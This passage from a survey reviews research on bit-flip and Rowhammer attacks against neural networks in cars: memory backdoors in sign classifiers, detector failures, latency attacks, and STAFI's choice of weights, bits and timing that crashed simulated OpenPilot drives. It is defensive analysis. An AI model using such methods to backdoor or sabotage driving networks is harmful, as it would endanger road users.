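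Someone who knows the network and can put a pattern on a sign may be able to fool the network without tampering with the car's computer. The advantage of planting a backdoor in memory is that one pattern could work on many signs, as it did in OneFlip's digital tests.

According to *FIGhost* (2025), digital triggers are hard to use in the physical world and very sensitive to the surroundings. Other researchers have therefore used stickers, traffic cones and laser points as triggers, and planted the backdoors during training, when the network can learn to recognise a trigger under many conditions. Bit flips are much less able to make a network do this, because they have to work with features the network already has.

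*FlipVLA* (2026) explores bit-flip backdoors in models that control robots, using the presence of an ordinary object as the trigger. In a preliminary analysis, a few of the model's existing internal signals were enough to detect each of three objects, so such signals may sometimes be enough to activate a backdoor. An ordinary object would be easier to place in a camera's view than a precise pattern of pixels, but the model studied was not a traffic-sign classifier.

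### What the attacker must know

All these backdoors require the attacker to know the network's weights and run a program on the same machine as the network. In a car, the attacker would also have to gain access to the car's computer. The OneFlip team concluded for these reasons that "the practical risk remains low".

Qiang Zeng, who led the team, sounded more worried in an interview with *SecurityWeek*, calling the risk high for an attacker with moderate resources. He argued that large companies often publish or sell their models, which makes the weights easy to obtain, and that attackers can run code beside a network on cloud services, desktops and phones. The two assessments, neither of which is based on a test of a car, are compatible because Zeng's assumes that the attacker can do both.

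An attacker who knows only an older version of the weights may not succeed. After the team trained the traffic-sign network a little further, the average success rate of their prepared combinations fell to about 5%, even when they also tried neighbouring bits. The best combination still worked more than 99% of the time, but an attacker would have to identify it.

Zeng told *SecurityWeek* that planting an effective backdoor without knowing the network's weights was still an open challenge, although attacks that only destroy accuracy, such as the one by Abumandour and colleagues, can work without that knowledge.

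### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A standard accuracy test uses ordinary pictures, so it misses a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears. Adding more ordinary pictures makes the accuracy measurement more precise but doesn't show how the network responds to the trigger. To find the backdoor, the tester would need to know the trigger, or something close to it.

The small loss on ordinary pictures is also easy to overlook. For a network with 90.85% accuracy, results from two random sets of 12,630 pictures would typically differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. OneFlip's loss of 0.16 points is within that range, so a tester who looks only at overall accuracy would probably see nothing unusual. Someone who ran the same pictures before and after the attack could compare the answers one by one and notice about 20 changes, or more if some gains and losses cancelled out.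 On ImageNet, the average loss amounts to one or two pictures in 50,000.

Developers usually test a network before they deploy it, so they can also miss an attack that comes afterwards. The attack changes only the copy in memory, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy from disk will examine a network without the backdoor. Even if developers test the running copy regularly, an attacker can flip a bit between tests.

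Restarting the program doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. Operating systems often keep copies of recently used files in memory to avoid reading them from disk again. Tol and colleagues flipped bits in the copy in memory, and the operating system would keep supplying this damaged version to any program that opened the file. The backdoor disappears only when the computer discards that copy and reads the original from disk.

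Models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. A traffic-sign network's accuracy would fall by the same amount if it made 20 errors scattered across 43 classes or misread 20 stop signs as speed-limit signs. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) similarly found that the drop in accuracy did not fully describe a bit flip's effect on language models and models that combine language with images.

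Inspecting a network's weights can reveal backdoors that accuracy tests miss. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for unusual patterns in the weights of the last layer, without running the network on any pictures. Their method detected 97.17% of the backdoored networks in a collection of more than 5,000, some of them created by bit flips, and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. It takes about a millisecond per network, but to catch a Rowhammer attack it has to examine the copy in memory after the bits have been flipped.

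## From classifying images to detecting obstacles

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. A car also has to know where each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist is, so it uses an object detector. Bit flips in the weights damage both kinds of network, but a detector can fail in more ways, some far more dangerous than others.

### How a detector finds objects

The first part of a detector, the backbone, turns the picture into a grid of features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. It is often a classifier without its last layer. Developers first train it to classify ImageNet pictures, then train the whole detector on pictures in which people have drawn a box around every object. ResNet50, whose accuracy Lin and colleagues reduced to chance on a graphics card, is a common backbone.

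Later layers use the features to propose thousands of candidate objects. *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (Sistla, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. Each candidate has a box, an "objectness" score for how likely the box is to contain anything, and a probability for each class. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability to get a confidence score. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. The detector then discards every candidate below a threshold, which was 0.25 in the paper's tests.

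Several of the remaining candidates usually surround the same object. A filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes any others that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.67.

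### Five ways to fail

The table shows what each kind of failure is likely to do to a car if no other sensor corrects it.

| Failure | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box around a pedestrian | Collision, because the car does not brake |
| Phantom object | A box on an empty road | Needless braking, with a risk of being hit from behind |
| Wrong class | A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian | Often minor, but the car may misjudge how the object will move |
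| Wrong position | A box in the wrong lane | Collision if the car's own lane seems clear, needless braking if it seems blocked |
| Late answer | A correct box that arrives after a delay | Late braking, and a collision if there is too little room left |

### Why a classifier's accuracy does not carry over

A ruined classifier still assigns a class to every image, so its accuracy falls to the chance level. A detector has no equivalent level because it can report any number of objects, including none. If a flipped bit in a weight lowers all the confidence scores, the detector reports no obstacles, and if it raises them all, the detector reports obstacles everywhere. Both failures would give very poor test results, but the first might cause a car to hit an obstacle, while the second might make it stop for no reason.

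Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision. A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Researchers rank the boxes by confidence and plot precision against recall as they move down the list. Average precision is the area under this curve, and the final score is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

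This score can be misleading about safety, as Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) show in *Hardware faults that matter*. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a set of pictures but also reports ten phantom cars. Average precision stays at 100% if the phantoms all have lower confidence than the real cars, but drops to 50% if they all have higher confidence. Either way, the self-driving car would have to deal with ten phantoms, provided they all pass the confidence threshold.

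The score also doesn't show how errors are spread over the pictures. In one of the team's tests, random bit flips in the weights of YOLOv3 cut its average precision on KITTI, a collection of driving pictures, from 89.4% to 34.4%. Errors in a few pictures can cause a large drop. In an example the team gives for the same detector and dataset, results changed for only 3.2% of the pictures, but the detector reported so many phantom objects with high confidence in those pictures that it lowered the score for the whole set.

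### What flipped weights do to a detector

Qutub and colleagues counted the pictures in which a fault changed the number of missed or phantom objects. They tested three detectors with FP32 weights on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, flipping random bits in software and undoing each flip after one picture. Between 1.5% and 4.2% of flips in the weights changed the result. The range for Faster R-CNN was 1.5% to 1.8%, close to the roughly 1.4% of flips (one in 70) that Hong and colleagues' results imply are harmful in classifiers.

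The table shows the average damage in the affected pictures. KITTI and Lyft contain driving scenes, and COCO contains everyday ones.

| Detector | Pictures | Phantoms added per picture | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | KITTI | 59 | 21.7% |
| YOLOv3 | Lyft | 145 | 21.3% |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 198 | 23.3% |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 7 | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0 | 29.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0 | 9.6% |

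The same kind of fault can affect two detectors very differently. YOLOv3 mostly reported phantom objects, which covered 81% of the average affected KITTI picture. Faster R-CNN reported no phantoms but lost nearly a third of the objects it had correctly detected on KITTI. Its average precision hardly changed, so anyone relying on that standard measure would have overlooked the missed objects, which are more likely than phantoms to cause a collision.

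A higher confidence threshold would not remove YOLOv3's phantoms. The average confidence of its detections in affected KITTI pictures rose from 0.52 to 1.00. This is probably because YOLOv3 converts each sum into a score between 0 and 1, so a very large positive sum gives a score of almost exactly 1.

An attacker who chooses the bits can do much more damage. Galil and colleagues extended their sign-bit attack to detectors, changing only weights in the backbone. One flip reduced the average precision of Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from 38% to 1% on COCO, and a second reduced it to zero. One flip in a version of YOLOv8 reduced its average precision from 33% to 5%.

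A detector can score near zero and still locate objects, because average precision counts an accurately outlined object with the wrong class as a failure. In one example, the damaged Mask R-CNN drew an accurate outline around a dog but gave it the wrong class. A car could still avoid an obstacle that its detector had mislabeled. The damaged YOLOv8 missed the same dog and reported a bird on the dog's tail. Galil and colleagues do not say how common each kind of error was. In the random-flip tests by Qutub and colleagues, errors in the label alone were rare, and most false detections also had a badly placed box or matched no real object.

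In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) tested lasting faults in the weights of a small version of YOLOv3. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the number of detected objects or their labels, or moved the top-ranked box by more than 5%. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. This is consistent with the sign-bit attack, because Ruospo and colleagues chose faults at random, while Galil and colleagues looked for the few weights whose signs matter most.

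Complex scenes were more vulnerable. In a picture of several horses, the faulty detector reported a single sheep. But the team used only seven pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would make errors on a busy street.

Driving networks often do several jobs at once. *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) tested the effect of damaging the weights of YOLOP, which detects objects and also marks lane lines and the drivable part of the road. Lane-line detection degraded most, while object detection tended to worsen gradually rather than collapse. But the damage was mainly controlled random noise added to the weights, which is much milder than multiplying a weight by 2¹²⁸, so these results are weak evidence about Rowhammer.

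### Lidar and multi-camera detectors

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, or combine pictures from several cameras in one network. The networks in both kinds of system also multiply inputs by stored weights, so the error from an oversized weight should spread through them in much the same way. However, no published test appears to have measured how flipped bits in the weights affect what either kind of system detects.

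Existing lidar studies mostly alter the input. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors were fragile when an attack removed points from the sparse scans of a 32-beam lidar. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and examined how detection errors, even slight ones, affect the software that predicts movement and plans the route. These studies help show which detection errors matter, but not how likely a bit flip is to cause them.

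### Delaying the answer

Sistla and colleagues used bit flips to slow a detector down. The duplicate filter may have to compare every candidate with every other, so the work can grow with the square of the number of candidates. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and 38,000 form about 722 million.

The attacker looks for weights that raise the objectness scores of empty background. The attack also shrinks the boxes so that fewer overlap and the filter deletes fewer of them. The attacker must know the network's weights and have some sample pictures. The table shows the largest delay for each dataset. BDD100K contains driving scenes, and Pascal VOC contains everyday scenes.

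| Detector | Pictures | Flips | Candidates before | Candidates after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 31 | 125 | 38,457 | 3.5 ms | 71.6 ms |
| YOLOv3 | Pascal VOC | 6 | 128 | 33,200 | 1.8 ms | 12.6 ms |
| YOLOv3 | BDD100K | 18 | 127 | 31,640 | 0.7 ms | 17.7 ms |

The longest delay, 71.6 milliseconds, was 20.4 times the normal time. A car at 100 km/h travels about 2 metres during that delay. This could matter in an emergency stop, but it is short compared with the car's braking distance. On driving scenes the longest delay was 17.7 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about half a metre.

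The factor of 20.4 probably overstates how much the whole detector slows down. The normal times are so short that they appear to cover only the duplicate filter, not the network's calculations, which would take the same time before and after the attack.

A slow filter could still fall behind the camera. Rech (2022) says in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* that a moving car needs to process at least 40 pictures per second, which leaves 25 milliseconds for each. At 71.6 milliseconds per picture, the filter could handle only 14 per second. The car would have to skip pictures or let them queue, and queuing would make the delay keep growing.

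The number of candidates does not fully explain the delay. On COCO, YOLOv4 had slightly more candidates than YOLOv3 after the attack but took only 6.4 milliseconds. YOLOv7 took 69 milliseconds with about 10,700 candidates. The same attack could therefore be serious on one system and hardly noticeable on another.

The attack also creates phantom detections and lowers recall, so a car might brake for obstacles that do not exist before the delay matters. The team changed the bits in software and left flipping them with Rowhammer to future work. Producing 31 particular flips in real memory would be difficult for the same reasons as producing the long chains of flips needed to attack quantised classifiers. Copying the pattern of flips to related detectors, with 50 to 70 flips and no further optimisation, made them 2 to 13 times slower.

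### What neutron beams reveal

Other researchers have studied detectors on faulty hardware by placing running chips in a beam of neutrons. Neutrons created by cosmic rays occasionally disturb ordinary electronics, and a beam produces the same effect much faster. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of graphics processor in beams about 100 million times as intense as the natural background. Their data correspond to more than 380,000 years of normal operation.

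The team called an error tolerable if it changed the network's output numbers but not its detections, and critical if it changed the detections. In *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars?*, a talk on this research, Rech (2022) gave the share of errors that were critical, with and without error-correcting code (ECC).

| Network | Critical errors, ECC off | Critical errors, ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, first version (detector) | 8% | 61% |
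| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet (classifier) | 8% | 16% |

Error correction (ECC) raises the share of critical errors because it removes most errors in the processor's own small memories, and most of those were harmless. The remaining errors come from the circuits that calculate and schedule work, where one fault can corrupt many results at once. According to Rech, YOLO had about ten times as many errors with ECC off. For every 1,000 errors without ECC, 80 of them critical, there would be about 100 with it, 61 of them critical. ECC thus prevented most errors but only about a quarter of the critical ones.

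These rates do not apply directly to Rowhammer. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues studied faults in the processor core and excluded the main memory, which Rowhammer targets. ECC's poor performance against core faults is therefore weak evidence of how well it would stop Rowhammer. Unlike neutrons, which strike at random, an attacker can also choose harmful bits.

In *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors* (2021), Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues irradiated a DRAM chip that held a network's weights, though the network only classified handwritten digits. Some bits flipped once, others became stuck, and some faults affected up to 2,048 addresses together. A 100-megabyte network stored in such memory would have a single flip about every 380 years at the natural rate the team calculated, whereas Rowhammer can cause thousands of flips in a day.

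### Isolated misses and repeated misses

A self-driving car's tracking software follows each object across video frames, so the car does not rely on a single picture. If the detector misses an object, the software can keep tracking it for a short time. It can also wait for several detections before accepting a new object, which filters out brief false detections. Both methods work well against errors that quickly disappear.

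Suppose an uncorrupted detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of missing the pedestrian in ten given frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, and a run of ten misses would occur about once in 11,000 years of continuous driving with a pedestrian in view.

A corrupted weight changes this because the detector uses the same weight for every frame. Successive frames look similar, so an error that makes the detector miss the pedestrian in one frame will probably make it miss the pedestrian in the next. The table shows how the risk grows with the share of frames missed. In the last column, the detector occasionally finds the pedestrian.

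| Frames missed | Ten misses in a row | At least 10 misses in 15 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 4 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 95% | 60% | more than 99.9% |

Even a healthy detector's misses are not fully independent from frame to frame. A pedestrian who is hard to see because of darkness or a parked car is usually still hard to see a thirtieth of a second later. If each miss made a miss in the next frame 80% likely, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row would be about one in 150. The healthy detector's real risk is therefore well above one in 10 trillion. Its misses normally end when the view improves, though, while errors from a corrupted weight can continue.

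This difference also affects fault detection. Rech reports that comparing successive frames can catch up to 92% of critical neutron errors, because similar pictures should give similar detections. But a corrupted weight gives similar wrong detections for similar pictures, so this check might catch the change when the bit flips but would probably miss the wrong detections that follow.

Qutub and colleagues tested lasting faults in YOLOv3 on 126 consecutive frames from the front camera of a Lyft car. In each of 1,000 tests, they fixed one randomly chosen exponent bit of one weight at 1 for the whole sequence. A Rowhammer flip from 0 to 1 would have the same effect. A simple tracker counted an error as persistent if it appeared in roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 frames, or half a second.

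Faults in the top exponent bit caused persistent phantoms 96% of the time, and the phantoms covered more than 81% of the picture on average. The rate averaged 3% across all 32 bits of a weight, almost exactly what the top bit alone would produce. The high rate for that bit fits what Hong and colleagues found in their classifier without ReLU, since YOLOv3 also lets some negative values pass between layers.

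Persistent misses were much rarer, although in the worst cases about 63% of the area of correctly detected objects disappeared. A random harmful flip in YOLOv3 is therefore more likely to create many phantom objects than to hide an obstacle, which suggests that needless braking is a more likely result than a collision. Faster R-CNN might behave differently, since single flips made it lose objects without adding phantom ones, but the team did not test it on video.

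## Simulated drives with corrupted weights

Qutub and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on recorded video, which plays the same way whatever the detector reports, so their test can't show whether a car would crash. In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software controls a virtual car, so braking slows the car and changes the next camera image. Researchers can corrupt the network, let the car drive and count the collisions.

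This feedback can correct an error or compound it. If a brief error makes the car speed up, later pictures will show it too close to the vehicle ahead, and the software will brake. If the error persists, each wrong command can leave the car in a worse position for the next one.

### When an error becomes dangerous

An error matters only if it changes the car's motion when there is too little room to recover. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, express this as a safety margin:

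δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive.

In one of their examples, a car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) with a margin of 20 metres. Another vehicle moved into its lane, cutting the margin to 2 metres. At that moment the team raised the first car's throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and it crashed. The same error might have done no harm with a 20-metre margin.

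The effect of a fault also depends on the manoeuvre. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on an embedded computer connected to a simulator and discarded some of the camera images. With 10% of the images missing, the car completed 94% of the drives in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one.

### Early searches for dangerous faults

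Most random faults have no noticeable effect on a moving car, so researchers need a way to find the few that do. In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) built a tool that injects random faults into NVIDIA's driving software during simulated drives. They published no results because the software was proprietary.

The study that defined the safety margin gives results for both NVIDIA's software and Baidu's Apollo. In 2,400 drives with the NVIDIA software, the team flipped random bits in the results of the graphics processor's calculations. About 2% of these faults changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and none made the car unsafe. Another 7% crashed or froze the software.

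The team considered 41 kinds of wrong output, such as a missing obstacle or full throttle, at each of 2,400 moments in a drive. Simulating all 98,400 combinations at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days, so the team built a statistical model, called a Bayesian network, to predict how each wrong output would change the car's motion. They then looked for wrong outputs that would turn a positive safety margin negative.

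This search took less than four hours and found 561 faults in three Apollo drives. When the team simulated them, 460 caused a hazard, defined as the car coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. Most of the hazards involved a pedestrian. The 460 faults occurred at only 68 of 7,200 moments, typically when the software first detected a pedestrian or began to brake. In a drive with no other vehicle in the car's lane, the search found no dangerous faults.

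These results don't apply directly to Rowhammer. The team assumed that error correction protected the memory, so they corrupted calculations and outputs but not stored weights. Random faults did little harm partly because the software kept recalculating its outputs from new sensor data, but new data would not repair a flipped weight.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) tested changes to stored weights in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Changing one random weight, using values of up to 10,000, did less damage than corrupting the network's intermediate results, probably because a network has many weights and does not use all of them for every image. But a single bit flip in an FP32 weight can produce a value far larger than 10,000.

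### OpenPilot as a test case

Two later studies flipped bits in the weights of OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. OpenPilot has more than 10,000 users, who have driven over 100 million miles with it, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, so a car with OpenPilot is not fully self-driving.

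OpenPilot relies on Supercombo, a network with 5.8 million weights, to estimate where the lane lines are, how far away the vehicle ahead is and what path the car should follow. Other software turns these estimates into steering, throttle and brake commands. A classifier still gives the right answer after a small error if the right class keeps the highest score, but an error in an estimated distance or path can affect the car's motion directly.

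In 2024, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, flipped two bits in one FP32 weight before each simulated drive. There are about 2.9 billion ways to choose two bits within one weight of Supercombo, far too many to simulate. (The paper's figure of 5.8 billion counts each pair twice.) The team therefore ranked the weights by importance:

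I(w) = (g × w)²

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient of the network's error with respect to that weight. The table shows the results on a curved road.

| Weights chosen | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Collision | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no flips) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| 500 most important | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
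| 50 most important | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Collisions were rare, largely because OpenPilot often raised an alert and handed control back to the driver. After random flips, it usually did so because the planning software could not find a workable path. These planning alerts occurred in 19.8% of drives with random flips, but in only 4.0% of drives with flips in the 50 most important weights. Flips in important weights were therefore harder for OpenPilot's checks to catch, perhaps because the wrong outputs were still plausible.

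The team also tested Learning by Cheating, a research network that drives without human supervision and has no safety checks. Random flips caused accidents in 5.9% of its drives, and flips in the 50 most important weights caused them in 14%.

In one of these tests, the damaged weight belonged to a part of the network that controls only left turns. When the car turned left, one of the five points marking its path was wrong, and the car went too wide and hit a wall. A flipped weight can be harmless until the car reaches a situation that depends on it.

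### STAFI: choosing the bits and the moment

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, developed STAFI, a method that chooses both which bits to flip and when to flip them. It has three steps:

1. **Find important weights.** The program ranks Supercombo's weights on recorded drives, using the same formula as Schmedding and colleagues, and keeps the top 100.
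2. **Choose the bits.** It flips candidate bits in these weights one at a time and measures how far the predicted path moves. To cause acceleration, it looks for the largest forward shift, and to cause steering, the largest shift to one side. It keeps the most effective bit and repeats the search for a second one. Most of the chosen bits were sign or exponent bits.
3. **Choose the moment.** During the drive, the program waits for a dangerous situation. It triggers acceleration when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap is short, for example less than 2.5 seconds at the car's current speed. It triggers steering when the car is moving fast near the edge of its lane.

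The team tested STAFI on OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA. Each drive lasted up to 60 seconds and began at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curved road, a slowdown to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. The bit flips were meant to cause one of five faults: acceleration, left steering, right steering, or acceleration combined with left or right steering. The team ran each combination of scenario and fault type 20 times, for a total of 400 drives.

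| Moment | Bits flipped | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision | Average time to first hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 13.91 s |
| Random | In top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 17.74 s |
| Random | In top 20 weights | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 12.76 s |
| Random | Chosen by STAFI | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% | 6.50 s |
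| Dangerous | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6.40 s |
| Dangerous | In top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10.71 s |
| Dangerous | In top 20 weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% | 6.64 s |
| Dangerous | Chosen by STAFI | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% | 3.64 s |

Flipping randomly chosen bits caused no collisions. Bits chosen by STAFI and flipped at dangerous moments caused forward collisions in 24.5% of drives and side collisions in 61%, so 85.5% of drives ended in a crash. The first hazard came after 3.64 seconds on average, and the collision after 5.1 seconds.

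According to the abstract, STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best alternative. That ratio compares the sums of two hazard rates, 118.25% for STAFI and 4% for flipping random bits in the top 20 weights. Adding the rates counts some drives twice, and a quarter of the 4% is lane departures that also happened without any flips. The collision rates, 85.5% for STAFI and 3% for random bits, are easier to interpret.

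### Which bits and when

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. At random moments, flipping STAFI's bits caused collisions in 80.5% of drives, while flipping random bits caused none. Waiting for a dangerous moment raised the collision rate for STAFI's bits only to 85.5%, and the increase could be partly due to chance. Timing had a clearer effect on how often the car came too close to the vehicle ahead, which rose from 31% to 42.25%, and on how soon the first hazard occurred.

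The test probably understates how much timing matters. The random moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. Bit flips on an empty road would presumably have caused fewer collisions.

The comparison also makes random flips look safer than they are, because the team flipped only sign bits in all the comparison runs, whereas STAFI could also choose the more harmful exponent bits. Schmedding and colleagues did not limit their random flips to sign bits, and about a fifth of those drives ended with OpenPilot returning control to the driver.

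Timing matters more when an attack is brief. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) used the same version of OpenPilot but tampered with its steering, throttle and brake commands. Attacks that began at a random time and lasted 2.5 seconds caused hazards in 53.5% of drives. The rate was 83.4% when the team chose the timing, duration and strength to suit the situation. In one set of acceleration attacks, none that began before about 24 seconds into the drive caused a hazard. A flipped weight avoids this limitation because it can persist until a dangerous situation arises.

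### How often the car hit the vehicle ahead

STAFI's overall collision rates depend heavily on the mix of fault types, since four of the five involved steering. The table shows the results for each type when the flips happened at dangerous moments.

| Intended effect | Forward collision | Side collision | Average time to first hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Steering left | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
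| Steering right | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
| Acceleration and steering left | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Acceleration and steering right | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |

The acceleration fault, which made the car hit the vehicle ahead in 35 of 80 drives, is the closest to a failure to detect an obstacle. But STAFI looked for bits that changed the car's predicted path, so this is not a direct test of obstacle detection. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the damaged network still detected the vehicle ahead, and they give no separate results for the scenario with a full stop for an obstacle.

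The team ran a smaller test on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with FP16 weights, covering only acceleration faults on the curved road and at the intersection. The chosen flips caused forward collisions in 11 of 40 drives (27.5%) and no side collisions. This test can't show whether the new version steers more safely, because acceleration faults caused no side collisions in the old version either. The forward collision rate was lower than in the old version, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because this test left out the full stop and the vehicle cutting in.

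Neither OpenPilot study tested a quantised network. The closest evidence comes from models that use camera images and written instructions to choose a robot's movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of such models. In one set of simulated tasks, three chosen flips cut a robot's success rate from 88% to zero in 50 attempts, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Models that produce movements by a different method needed about 100 to 300 chosen flips.

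Gao and colleagues argue that modest errors can grow as the robot keeps acting on their consequences. The same could happen in a car, so 8-bit weights might not protect a driving network from well-chosen bit flips. But picking up objects is very different from driving, and the number of flips needed could also differ.

### From simulated flips to Rowhammer

Zhao and colleagues made all their flips in software. An attacker could plausibly produce the same two flips with Rowhammer if the memory had as many weak cells as Abumandour and colleagues found in their server. With only 0.01 weak cells per million, the chance of matching two given bits in different pages would be about one in 600,000. The attacker could try other pairs of bits, but flipping those might affect the car less.

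STAFI also assumes that the flips can take effect at exactly the right moment. Hammering takes time, and an attacker might not know what the car is doing. The results suggest that precise timing isn't essential, since the chosen bits caused almost as many collisions when they were flipped at random moments. But if the flips came too early, the car might malfunction on an empty road, where the driver would have time to notice and switch the system off.

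Both OpenPilot studies focused on double flips because common error-correcting codes (ECC) can't correct them, but these codes normally detect two flips in the same block of memory. The computer would then usually stop or restart the affected program instead of continuing with the damaged weight. A driver-assistance system could sound an alarm and hand control to the driver, while a driverless car would need to switch to a backup computer or make an emergency stop. Suddenly losing the driving software could itself be dangerous, but the simulations modeled a different failure, in which the errors go undetected.

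ECC might even correct both of STAFI's flips. It commonly checks memory in blocks of 64 bits, each holding two FP32 weights. STAFI's search, as the paper describes it, does not require the two bits to be in the same block. If they were in different blocks, ECC would correct each one as a single flip.

The simulated collisions are therefore most relevant to cars whose memory has no ECC. In such a car, the attacker might need only one flip. Schmedding and colleagues compared kinds of flips in the research network and found that single flips in the exponent caused more hazards than double flips.

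Yuan and Kurdahi point out that simulations also leave out some effects of real vehicle computers, such as small variations in timing. Their tests included embedded hardware, but they flipped bits in the processors' registers rather than in stored weights.

### What a driver or emergency brake could prevent

Zhao and colleagues do not report simulating a driver who could intervene or an automatic emergency braking system. Their simulation may also have lacked some of OpenPilot's usual limits. In a real car, OpenPilot sends its commands through a device called Panda, which blocks extreme ones, such as acceleration above 2 metres per second squared. Zhou and colleagues explain that these checks are inactive when OpenPilot runs in CARLA. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) adds a virtual copy of Panda to make the simulation more realistic,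 but the STAFI paper does not mention one. Such limits could make a sudden swerve less severe, but they would not stop the car from accelerating gently into an obstacle.

Researchers often assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. STAFI's acceleration faults led to a collision after 5.3 seconds on average, so an attentive driver might have time to brake. Faults aimed only at steering caused the first hazard after 1.3 to 2.2 seconds, before a typical driver would respond. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference when they tampered with OpenPilot's commands. Their simulated driver halved collisions from sudden acceleration but prevented none from sudden steering.

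The tests by Chen, Xiao and colleagues more closely resemble a failure of obstacle detection. Using OpenPilot 0.9.7 and a different simulator, MetaDrive, they introduced errors of 10 to 38 metres into the network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, leaving the weights intact. Without any protection, every drive with these errors ended in an accident.

| Protection | Accidents prevented |
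|---|---|
| Emergency braking that relies on the corrupted estimate | 19% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking that relies on the corrupted estimate | 51% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% |

If a flipped weight caused similar errors in the distance estimate, the result would depend heavily on whether the emergency brake had its own sensor. According to Chen and colleagues, some cars use the same network for both functions, and some switch emergency braking off while the driver-assistance system is active.

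Even with no injected errors, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 simulated drives when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. These drives began at 50 mph. In STAFI's slower drives, OpenPilot had no collisions without bit flips.

Emergency braking was much less effective against steering errors. Even with its own sensor, it prevented only 41% of the accidents that occurred when the team corrupted the network's estimate of how sharply the car should turn. A driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48%, and one who reacted after one second prevented 77.5%.

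## Whether the attack could reach a car on the road

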